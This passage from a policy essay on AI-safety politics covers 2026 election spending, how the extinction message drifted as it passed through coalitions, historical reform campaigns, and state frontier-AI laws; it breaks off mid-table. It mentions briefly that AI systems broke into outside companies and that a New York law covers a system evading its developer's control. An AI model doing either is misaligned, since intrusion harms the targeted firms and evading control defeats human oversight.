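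The populists had the best record. Gage credits them with beating all 11 of their targets, but that counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because he is on both groups' lists, so they beat ten people. Nine were Republicans running in a good year for Democrats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres after Guardrails Alliance spent against him and for her. His is the only defeat that the national swing cannot explain, though many things could have decided a single race.

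The Republican losses may matter more to the coalition than the Democratic wins. Public First had tried to build a group of Republicans who owed something to supporters of regulation, but most of them will not be in Congress. Republican politicians may conclude that backing AI safety brings money but not enough votes to win in a bad year.

### A rival majority

Supporters of the AI industry also have to hold together people who want different things. An essay in City Journal proposes a "pro-AI majority" of groups that agree about AI and disagree about almost everything else. It uses seven voter "tribes" identified by Echelon Insights. The coalition would start with three of them, which total 42% of the electorate: enthusiasts for nearly every new technology (13%), optimists about innovation who are mostly Republican (17%), and college-educated, centre-left optimists (12%). The largest tribe,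 at 18%, is young people who are sceptical of AI but do not strongly oppose it. The coalition would need about 44% of them to reach half the electorate.

That assumes it keeps everyone in the first three tribes, which is optimistic, since the centre-left group already views AI slightly unfavourably. The essay proposes "diffusionism", or putting AI's abilities in as many hands as possible. It recommends telling conservatives that this means free markets, the centre-left that it means reducing big companies' control, and the young that it means more power over their own lives. This comes close to building a conflationary alliance. All three groups could unite behind the word until Congress had to decide whether to break up a large AI company.

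Two of Leading the Future's candidates already disagree with its donors. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its biggest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Donalds supported state AI regulations that the donors oppose.

### Tests harder than blocking

Blocking a bill is the easiest thing for a coalition to do, and this one did so by a huge margin in 2025. It also held together when Cruz and Blackburn attempted a partial deal, which was somewhat harder. By early December 2026, it had not won a federal law restricting the development of advanced AI.

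States have done more. New York passed Bores's law, and Wiener and Rutinel wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. New York's legislature also voted in June 2026 for a one-year halt to permits for large data centres, although Maine's governor vetoed a similar bill. Democrats controlled the legislatures in all of these states, so this record shows that one party can pass such laws where it is strong, but not that Sanders's allies and Bannon's can write one together.

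In the new Congress, Democrats can use their House majority to hold hearings and summon AI executives without Republican help, but passing a law is harder. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The industry's allies can therefore block a bill by keeping the support of either 41 senators or the president.

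The industry still wants a federal law that overrides the states, so it could offer strict protections for children in a bill that also cancels the states' rules for the most advanced systems. Child-safety groups would then have to decide whether to turn down most of what they want for the sake of allies whose main fear many of them may not share.

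## How the message and the demands change as support widens

Groups that join a campaign for their own reasons also describe it in their own words. As worry about AI spread from researchers to senators and town meetings, people changed what they said about the danger and what they wanted done about it. This *message drift* plausibly happens because people who retell the argument drop details and keep the most alarming or familiar part, and new groups then replace the missing details with their own concerns.

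### Ten people in a row

The most direct evidence on retelling comes from *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), an experiment with 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute, and then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then discussed it with the third, and so on.

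In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Only 13 came up in the next conversation and three in the last, all distorted. People also added seven pieces of their own, two of which lasted to the end. The chains diverged too, as one turned to breastfeeding and another to Greenpeace protests. On average, 53% of what came up in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and by the tenth this had risen to 87%.

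The alarm lasted better than the facts. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, reassuring statements fell to about 11% of their original number by the tenth conversation, and alarming ones to about 24%. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to leave out the reassuring parts, though the tendency was weak. Listeners then moved a little under halfway from their own view towards the speaker's. If *a* is a listener's sense of danger from 0 to 1, and *m* is the alarming share of the statements that take a side, the listener ends up at

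a + 0.45 × (m − a)

Suppose Denise starts at 0.5 on AI and a friend's account of it is 80% alarming. She moves to about 0.64 and will probably make her own account a little more alarming when she tells her sister.

However, the volunteers were already fairly worried about chemicals, at about 0.65 on average. In computer simulations of the same process, a balanced message became alarming in a worried group and reassuring in a relaxed one. So alarm might not survive among people who think AI is mostly hype. Alarm doesn't always spread further than reassurance in experiments either. In a disaster game described in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false all-clear signals spread further than true warnings until later rounds.

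The argument for AI risk could lose its premises even if nobody preferred alarming news. After the first two conversations, each fact about triclosan had roughly a 20% chance of being left out of each retelling. Suppose the same chance applies to the conclusion that AI could kill everyone and to each of the five premises behind it. After three retellings, the conclusion has a 51% chance of surviving (0.8³), while all five premises have about a 4% chance of surviving together (0.8¹⁵). Someone who understood the argument might work out a missing premise from the others, but a person repeating facts about triclosan could not recover a missing fact that way.

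### The fidelity model

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent. Its members worried about ideas being distorted in retelling long before AI was a campaign issue. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) ranks ways of communicating by how accurately they convey an idea. The better ones have room for many ideas and for nuance, reach people in a setting where they might change their minds, and let the speaker adjust to their reactions. A long private conversation does well by these four criteria, while a heated argument on Twitter fails them all.

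Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate. A philosopher had set out the idea in a 15-page paper, with complications such as whether somebody else would have done the job anyway. The idea reached the public under headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan worried that people who met this version first would be harder to win over later. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which published Vaughan's essay, moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts and conferences.

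Moussaïd's volunteers' information degraded even though they talked face to face with no time limit. They had read for only 18 minutes, so an expert would have done better in the first conversation. But even an expert can't supervise the second, and a message meant for millions of people will pass through many conversations.

*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a reply by a campaigner who trains activists in social media, accepts most of the model but rejects the retreat from social media. It argues that if a movement stays away, other people will describe it there, and newcomers will meet what the essay calls an "almost you". Neither essay presents measurements. By 2026, AI safety groups no longer had much choice about engaging, because politicians and influencers were describing the danger whether or not the groups took part.

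### From superintelligence to data centres

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book, as quoted by Lawfare, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and anything like the present understanding of AI. The title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps only the first of these three conditions. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, drops that condition too, and says they believe that research will "inevitably" produce such machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone.

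The people who knew the argument best did some of the shortening themselves, and their blunt tone was deliberate. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist, and that somebody had to say what was happening. Soares did put the conditions back when he had the chance. Asked on the Clearer Thinking podcast whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said it would if people built it with anything like modern methods and the current understanding.

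ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid YouTube creators to make videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". That title replaces superintelligence with "AI" and the end of humanity with a threat to the viewer. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 across 2025 and 2026.

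Transformer reports that Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in Berkeley in February 2026. On 25 March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* quotes him calling AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race".

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with ten warnings about AI. Six concern jobs, and only one, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, gives a probability that AI will wipe people out (10 to 20%). The bill also cites a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. The bill itself would instead ban building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress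 had passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the gains with workers, and protected the public from higher electricity bills and environmental damage.

Parts of the bill still reflect the loss-of-control argument. Fewer data centres would slow the growth of computing power, and the bill would ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, which addresses the international race. But approval before release does not cover a system that a company trains and uses only in-house, where it could already seek power. The bill also lists 11 subjects for quarterly government reports on data centres, including water, noise and cooling chemicals, but none of them concerns what the AI systems inside can do.

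Other people's accounts gave even less prominence to the survival of humanity. Daly's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) began with safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. The word "existential" also took on new meanings. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Ocasio-Cortez listed surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills before speaking of "the existential harm AI poses to our society". Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the word to describe the wealthy accumulating power at everyone else's expense.

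However, the people who oppose data centres near their homes already had their own cause, and it did not come from mishearing a warning about superintelligence. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a week after the book came out and six months before the bill. More than a hundred people spoke against a proposed data centre, until past two in the morning, and almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. Sanders linked their cause to another one, attaching an old message to a demand that was already popular. In the triclosan experiment, by contrast, the message itself changed as people passed it on.

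Opponents of a local data centre and people worried about losing control of AI judge success differently. After a developer withdrew a data centre project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north. The withdrawal was a win for the neighbours in Matthews, but it changed nothing for the second group.

The drift went in both directions. By September, after a summer in which AI systems broke into outside companies, Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence itself.

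### Advertisements without AI

The trick video mentioned AI, unlike most of the election advertising that AI interests paid for. In December 2025, Leading the Future (2025) announced its first advertisements, which it said supported candidates who champion American leadership in AI. The one for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology investment and beating China, but never referred to AI directly, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

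The safety side did much the same. The Los Angeles Times found that the big exception was the Manhattan primary. There the industry's network pointed out that the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had once supported Alex Bores, and asked whether that was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". The network backed by Anthropic praised Bores for a law that would "hold big tech accountable", although Anthropic is itself a tech company. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million on the line* quotes Public First, the network's parent organisation, describing its voters as worried about AI's effects on "kids, workers, consumers, and the American economy", a list that does not include extinction.

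Leaving AI out of the advertisements made sense as advertising, since extinction had come last in the Seismic Foundation's test of messages. Such advertisements can't garble the argument, but they don't teach anyone about AI either. The spending may even have reduced discussion. Leicht's *The Flood*, a 2026 essay on political money, reports that heavy spending by the industry led some candidates to stop commenting on AI altogether.

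### The fight against corporate power

Other campaigners still talked about AI but presented the companies, rather than the technology, as the threat. Bores told Weigel that the industry wanted "unbridled control over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment". Safety researchers fear that people will lose control of AI, whereas Bores objects that the companies have too much control. Sanders likewise presented the data centre bill as a stand against "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs".

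Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that jobs, surveillance and data centres are "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires gathering power. On this view, safety advocates and populists are describing the same problem from different angles. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses Humans First of being a fake grassroots group.

They are partly right, since companies that race each other for profit have less time to make their systems safe. But the two accounts lead to different remedies. If the problem is who owns AI, public ownership might fix it, or Congress could break up the largest companies. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, a publicly owned one would be just as deadly, and breaking up a company might add another competitor to the race.

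The change of emphasis has also lost some support at both ends of the coalition. Phil Hazelden, a programmer worried about extinction, went to a London protest in February 2026 that PauseAI organised with a left-leaning group, and complained afterwards of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". Brian Merchant, who writes about labour and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk had alienated some people on the labour left. These are two people's impressions, and nobody has counted how many others felt the same way.

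### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026, police arrested a man for throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Transformer found that people in the AI field quickly condemned it too, while many outsiders joked about it or cheered online.

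Researchers on social movements call the influence of extremists on moderates the *radical flank effect*. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical group can help everyone in a movement by drawing attention to the cause, but it can also tarnish the whole movement, particularly if it turns violent. Social Change Lab's favourite example of a benefit is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the protests, but more moderate groups then made progress on home insulation.

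Blocking a road is very different from setting fire to a house, so the example is weak evidence about Altman's case. Leicht adds that moderates benefit only when the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals, which is difficult for AI safety groups that share donors and a vocabulary. Pew's survey that June found roughly the same level of concern about AI in daily life as a year earlier. The attack evidently didn't make people much less worried about AI, though it may have changed what they thought of the campaigners.

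### Demands that go out of date

Leicht's case against building an AI safety movement depends heavily on the prediction that the movement's demands will go out of date, with examples including a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training a model. Leicht argues that a movement built around either would be stuck with an unworkable demand, because so much depends on how good Chinese models are and on how developers divide computing power between training a system and running it.

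The GPT-4 demand did go out of date, but this caused less trouble than Leicht's theory predicts. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, signed the 2023 letter and later backed a prohibition on superintelligence. Sanders then cited both calls as precedents for halting data centres. Still, Leicht accepts that a small group of experts can change its demands quickly, and doubts only that a mass membership could. As of March 2026, the largest AI safety protest in US history had drawn about 200 people, so nobody had yet tried to change the demands of a mass movement.

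Leicht's second objection, that nobody can see the risk fall, has held up better. Some apparent wins may even do harm. If a company stopped releasing its most advanced models and used them only internally, campaigners might celebrate while the danger grew out of sight. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind to demand a pause. The company's chief executive was later asked whether he would support a pause if every other company joined, and Trazzi counted his reply, "I think so", as a success. Opponents of data centres, by contrast, could point to more than 25 projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025. A movement that needs victories to keep its members will be tempted to shift towards campaigns with results it can count.

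The third danger is capture, in which a neighbouring cause with a simpler story takes over the organisation. *The Flood* describes a possible case. In mid-2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would have turned the strongest state laws on advanced AI into a tougher federal law and, in exchange, cancelled many other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht says the advertisements did not mention the draft's merits for safety and emphasised its supposed links to murders and school shootings.

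Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias. The group may also have judged that public opinion was moving its way and that a better deal would come, which Leicht calls a reasonable bet. In that case it was bargaining, and its aims had not changed. A better test will come if Congress offers strong rules for advanced AI but still wants to cancel the state laws. Leicht thinks most of the group's allies, such as unions and child-safety groups, would never accept that trade. If the group then turned down rules it had wanted for years to keep those allies, that would be hard to call anything but capture.

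### What happened to the Brexit voters

Leicht argues that nobody could transfer the varied supporters of Brexit to another cause, and points to the weak results of the UK Independence Party (UKIP) after the 2016 referendum. UKIP's share of the vote fell from about 13% in 2015 to 2% in 2017.

A reader commented on Leicht's essay that UKIP's coalition had since reassembled under the same leader, for similar reasons, around the complaint that elites had thwarted Brexit. That leader, Nigel Farage, has a new party, Reform UK, which won about 14% of the vote in 2024. UKIP's earlier share was similar, though that doesn't prove that the same people voted for both parties. But UKIP's collapse is poor evidence that such voters can't move on to another cause, since it came just after they had won what they wanted.

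The reader concludes that changing demands can be a strength for a populist movement, because each disappointment becomes a new grievance against the elite. A movement to pause AI could likewise blame every failure on the AI companies. This counts against Leicht's argument about whether the coalition would last, but the reader agrees with Leicht that demands which expand in this way seldom make good policy.

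### A demand that stays the same

Campaigners could try to avoid the whole problem by picking one demand and keeping it. A halt to superintelligence is the obvious candidate, and it compares well with the alternatives on some counts:

| Demand | Does it stay relevant as AI changes? | Can supporters see it succeed? | Would it reduce the risk of losing control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause above GPT-4 | No, later models are far beyond it | Yes | Briefly |
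| Halt to new data centres | Mostly | Yes, project by project | Indirectly, by slowing the growth of computing power |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Mostly | Yes, when a law passes | Somewhat, by revealing problems earlier |
| Halt to superintelligence | Yes, if someone can define it | Only as something that never happens | Yes, if governments can enforce it |

Some evidence suggests that politicians will accept the blunt version. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year, and that 112 backed its campaign on extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. Others had advised it to talk about "current issues". Alfour was describing the group's own work, and backing a campaign is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. ControlAI also paid for the 17-second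 trick, so it kept its demand fixed with lawmakers but allowed a much looser message for the public.

The main drawback is that somebody must eventually define superintelligence. If a ban takes effect only once everyone agrees that a system far surpasses people at everything, a company will already have built it. An enforceable ban therefore needs an earlier threshold, such as a limit on computing power or a score on a test of dangerous abilities, and those thresholds go out of date, as Leicht describes. At the San Francisco protest in March, Trazzi put off this difficulty by asking each company to pause if all the others did, without saying how a pause would work. Earlier American protests had drawn only around 25 people.

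A fixed demand can also make partial progress look like failure. Bores's law in New York requires AI companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents promptly, which might reveal a dangerous system early. Someone who marched for a halt could still see the law as a sell-out. The demand for a halt also offers little to a union member who thinks AI is overhyped, or to a family that wants a lower electricity bill.

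The bill that Sanders and Casar proposed in September would ban superintelligence, giving the public a permanent aim, and have a new federal regulator write the rules for other advanced systems. Denise could support the ban for years without following changes to the regulator's computing limit. But if the regulator quietly weakened the limit, she would need somebody she trusted to tell her.

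## Which earlier coalitions and reforms lasted

No AI law is old enough to show whether support like Denise's can protect it. California's law on the most advanced AI systems took effect only in January 2026. Older campaigns on other subjects have had time to win, lose or break up, and four of them are useful to compare because they differ in how many people backed them and how much those people knew.

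| Campaign | How wide was support? | What did supporters understand? | What did they demand? | What did they win? | What survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | 72% in polls | The danger, but little about weapons policy | A halt to the arms race by both superpowers | A non-binding House resolution | An organisation and, arguably, a change in Reagan's policy |
| Prohibition, 1917–33 | 46 of 48 states; no polls | The harm from drink, but many expected beer to stay legal | A ban on the alcohol trade | A constitutional amendment | State controls on alcohol sales |
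| Ozone treaty, 1987 | 83–0 in the US Senate | A rough picture of a damaged shield, often confused with global warming | Cuts in the chemicals responsible | Cuts of half, later a near-total phase-out | The treaty, which governments have repeatedly strengthened |
| Cap and trade, 2009–10 | About half the public | Very little; 24% knew it concerned the environment | A shrinking limit on carbon emissions | A House vote | No federal law |

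### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg and several peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The groups had already been asking the United States to stop, and Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if both countries had to stop.

Most Americans supported a nuclear weapons freeze in the early 1980s. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* cites five polls from 1983 in which support averaged 72% and opposition 20%, almost the same as the year before. Nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and it won in nine. Nuclear Watch New Mexico counts 10.7 million votes in favour out of about 18 million. The freeze also appealed to people who voted for Ronald Reagan. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports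 that when part of western Massachusetts voted on it in 1980, it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried.

Many supporters of a nuclear freeze knew little about the subject. In a Newsweek poll from the spring of 1982, 60% favoured a freeze and 43% had not heard of the campaign for one, so at least 3% favoured a freeze without having heard of the campaign. *Public mood*, a 1984 article in *Foreign Affairs*, found that Americans no longer thought anyone could win a nuclear war but had contradictory views about the Soviet Union. In a survey from the same period, about four in five wrongly believed that the United States would use nuclear weapons only if another country used them first.

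The campaign's results in Congress were much weaker than its poll numbers:

- On 5 August 1982 the House voted 204–202 to replace a freeze resolution with a milder one about arms reductions, as Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* records.
- On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278–149. It was not binding, and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that Reagan's supporters had added a clause ending any freeze that did not soon lead to reductions. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, counts 42 hours of debate on a measure of purely symbolic importance.
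- On 31 October 1983 the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58–40, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*.

The Democrats put a nuclear freeze in their platform in 1984, and Reagan won 49 states. Maar argues that the campaign failed to make the freeze a decisive issue because politicians used its popularity to win elections and then watered down the resolution, and because the White House took over the campaign's message. James Cicconi, a White House aide, argued that the administration could not co-opt any significant part of the movement without adopting the word "freeze". In March 1983 Reagan proposed a missile shield, which gave frightened voters another hope of safety. Leicht fears that politicians will placate voters worried about AI in a similar way.

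Wittner thinks the campaign achieved much more than its record in Congress suggests. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In autumn 1983, amid protests in America and Europe, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later said that officials had seen the movement as a serious threat to Reagan in the 1984 election.

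That is good evidence that the campaign worried the White House. It is weaker evidence that the campaign produced the treaties that followed, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted disarmament, and some historians argue that Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons. The freeze is a fairly clear counterexample to the claim that public support is enough. It had about as much support as a contested cause can get, and Congress enacted nothing that bound the president. However, a freeze also needed Soviet consent, which Congress could not supply. A pause in AI development that depends on China would have the same difficulty.

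### Prohibition

The groups behind Prohibition had even less in common than the critics of AI. In *Last Call* (2010), the historian Daniel Okrent identifies five: progressives, suffragists, populists, nativists and racists. Progressives hated the saloon because corrupt politicians organised there. Many suffragists wanted to protect women from drunken husbands, and nativists disliked immigrants' drinking habits and German-American brewers. The Anti-Saloon League turned these groups into a voting bloc by judging politicians only on whether they would vote for Prohibition, even if they drank heavily themselves.

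The campaign for national Prohibition won large majorities among legislators. In December 1917 the House approved the constitutional amendment by 282–128 and the Senate by 47–8, and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified it. There were no scientific opinion polls at the time, so we can't know how many Americans agreed. In Ohio, where the legislature had ratified the amendment, voters rejected it in a 1919 referendum by 479 votes out of about a million. Support for the amendment may have been much stronger in the legislatures than among the public.

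The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and many supporters expected beer and light wine to remain legal. In October 1919, Congress passed the Volstead Act, which banned both by setting the limit at 0.5% alcohol. Critch's theory of alliances built on an undefined word would predict trouble at this point. Some moderate supporters did feel deceived, though the alliance had already won and the law lasted another fourteen years.

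Repealing a constitutional amendment requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had written the Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition, said that its repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. It was repealed on 5 December 1933. The Depression had made the jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol very attractive, and the Anti-Saloon League had lost major donors, including John D. Rockefeller Jr. According to the historian David Kyvig, about 73% of the votes in the 1933 elections for state ratifying conventions went to candidates who favoured repeal.

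Prohibition achieved some of its aims. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimate that alcohol consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60 or 70%. But few people who benefited had a reason to organise in its defence. Women whose husbands drank less had no organisation that depended on the law. Bootleggers profited from it but could hardly lobby Congress openly, because their business was illegal.

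The rules that replaced Prohibition have lasted far longer than Prohibition did. Most states required alcohol producers, wholesalers and retailers to be separate businesses, and the wholesalers have defended that system ever since because it guarantees them a place in the trade.

Prohibition interfered with the daily habits of millions of people, which would have strained any coalition, so the coalition's mixed motives alone don't explain repeal. A law that makes five or ten AI companies publish safety plans requires nothing of most people, so they have no comparable reason to turn against it.

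### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The US Senate approved the treaty 83–0.

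Later agreements turned the Montreal Protocol's cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals into a phase-out, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty. Use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. In 2022, when hardly any environmental measure could attract Republican votes, the US Senate approved the treaty's Kigali Amendment, which covers a related group of coolants, by 69–27.

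Much of the public never clearly distinguished ozone loss from global warming. In the early 1990s Ann Bostrom and colleagues found that even well-educated Americans confused the two. A national survey led by Anthony Leiserowitz at Yale found in 2010 that large majorities still thought the ozone hole and spray cans contributed to global warming. People who believe this can't reliably tell which policy would help with which problem. The Montreal Protocol has lasted anyway, which suggests that a policy can endure without most voters being able to make that distinction.

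The ozone case is less damaging to a weaker claim, that the public needs at least a rough understanding of the problem. These surveys were mainly about global warming, which people misunderstood because they applied what they knew about ozone. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argues that the public grasped the ozone problem better than the climate problem because a shield with a hole in it was easy to picture. Someone who knew that spray cans damaged the shield and that this led to skin cancer had a rough but usable argument for banning CFCs. Few of the people who accept the AI risk claim seem to have an equally good argument for regulating AI. The Montreal Protocol succeeded despite public confusion, but that doesn't show it would have done as well if the public had had no idea how CFCs caused harm.

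The Montreal Protocol seems to have lasted more because of companies and experts than because of public understanding. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had resisted regulation for years. By 1986 it expected to have substitutes to sell, but they cost more than CFCs, so it wanted rules that would make its competitors switch too. Limits on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join, and a fund paid for poorer countries to change their equipment. Panels of scientists review the evidence at least every four years, and members can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without each legislature ratifying a new treaty.

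That last rule addresses Leicht's worry about demands that go out of date. Specialists followed the chemistry as the limits changed, so voters did not have to. But an AI company has much less reason than DuPont to welcome limits, because DuPont could replace one coolant with another, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for its most capable systems.

### Cap and trade

Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies buy and sell them. The House passed a bill to do this for carbon dioxide by 219–212 on 26 June 2009, with eight Republicans in favour. The plan failed in the Senate in 2010, according to *The Challenges of Climate Change Policy*, and never came to a vote there.

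The bill's main backer was the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), an alliance of environmental groups and large companies. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), USCAP planned for the companies to deliver Republican votes, which it needed because Democrats from fossil-fuel states reliably opposed limits on carbon.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blames the climate bill's failure on USCAP's strategy, in which members bargained with one another and with Congress but did little to organise the public. The campaign for health reform, by contrast, built a nationwide network, and Congress passed health reform in March 2010. Both efforts took place during the same recession and under the same president, which weakens the common explanations that the recession or the president caused the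 climate bill to fail.

Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) mentions a May 2009 Rasmussen poll that Skocpol cites. In that poll, 24% of voters knew that cap and trade had to do with the environment, 29% thought it concerned Wall Street, 17% chose health care, and the rest had no idea. In another poll that summer, about half of Americans supported the policy after the pollster described it.

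Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* gives more weight to Skocpol's argument that conservatives had moved sharply to the right and business no longer had the most influence in the Republican Party. As a result, the companies that received USCAP's concessions could not deliver what they had promised. AI safety donors who hope money will produce Republican votes face a similar risk.

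Skocpol's comparison with health reform has a weakness. Nearly all Democrats supported health reform, so it could pass without a Republican vote in either chamber. A national network of climate activists would have had to win over Democratic senators from coal and oil states, and the health campaign's success doesn't show that it could have. Skocpol suggested paying the money from emissions permits back to citizens as a regular dividend. Repeal would then have cost voters money, whether or not they understood the greenhouse effect.

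### What the four cases cannot establish

These four cases are famous, and campaigners remember them because they ended dramatically. A random sample of reforms would include many that passed and lasted unnoticed. The four also differ in nearly every respect: two concerned foreign governments, one changed people's private habits, and one depended on the price of a coolant. Almost any theory can be made to fit so few outcomes when the cases differ this much.

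Only two of the four campaigns won binding rules, so the other two, the freeze and cap and trade, are better evidence about winning reforms than about making them last. The evidence on public understanding is also uneven, since it comes from opinion polls in three cases and from historians' reconstruction in the fourth. The four cases can disprove a universal rule, such as "mass support is enough", but they cannot show how much understanding improves a coalition's chances.

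### Why some reforms outlast attention

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines what happened to a group of American reforms after they passed. He argues that the fight over a reform continues after the vote, and that the losers often stay attentive after the winners lose interest. Reforms tend to last when they change who has power and what people have invested in. New beneficiaries defend them, companies spend money adapting to them, and new institutions replace those that served the old policy.

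Patashnik counts airline deregulation as a success. From 1978 Congress let airlines choose their own fares and routes, and it later abolished the agency that had set them. New airlines started up, and the old ones rebuilt their networks around hubs. Within a few years, restoring the old rules would have disrupted the whole industry, and no agency was left to do it. The tax reform of 1986 was less durable. Congress lowered tax rates and closed many loopholes but kept the power to create new ones. Nobody had organised a business around a simple tax code, and over the following years Congress filled it with exceptions again.

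A little arithmetic shows why investment matters. Suppose a law makes a company spend *B* to set up a compliance system and *a* a year to run it for *T* years. Stopping the law before it passes saves the company

B + aT

while repealing it after the company has set up the system saves only aT. If the system costs $30 million to build and $4 million a year to run, then over ten years the company's reason to fight falls from $70 million to $40 million. It may even come to like the law if a new competitor would have to spend the same $30 million.

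These figures are invented, and even the larger one is small for companies the size of OpenAI. These companies are probably more concerned about what a modest law might lead to, and past spending does not reduce that concern.

Attention is likely to fade in any case. In a 1972 essay on environmentalism, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle with five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores.
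2. The public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored.
5. The issue gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it had at the start.

Downs thought the issue-attention cycle applied to problems that most people do not suffer from directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are no longer exciting. The nuclear freeze campaign seems to fit. Wittner reports that media coverage fell rapidly after 1983, and the movement dwindled although most warheads remained.

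Loss of control over AI meets the first two of Downs's conditions. It may not meet the third, because companies keep releasing more capable systems and each could revive interest. But Downs observed that the agencies and programmes created in the second stage often keep working through the fifth. If that is right, what governments set up during the alarm of autumn 2026 may matter more than how many people were alarmed.

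### Who would defend the state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on *frontier* AI, meaning the most advanced systems. All three apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes a system that evades its developer's control, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before training a more powerful system.

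| State and law | Signed | In force | What changed along the way | Likely defenders |
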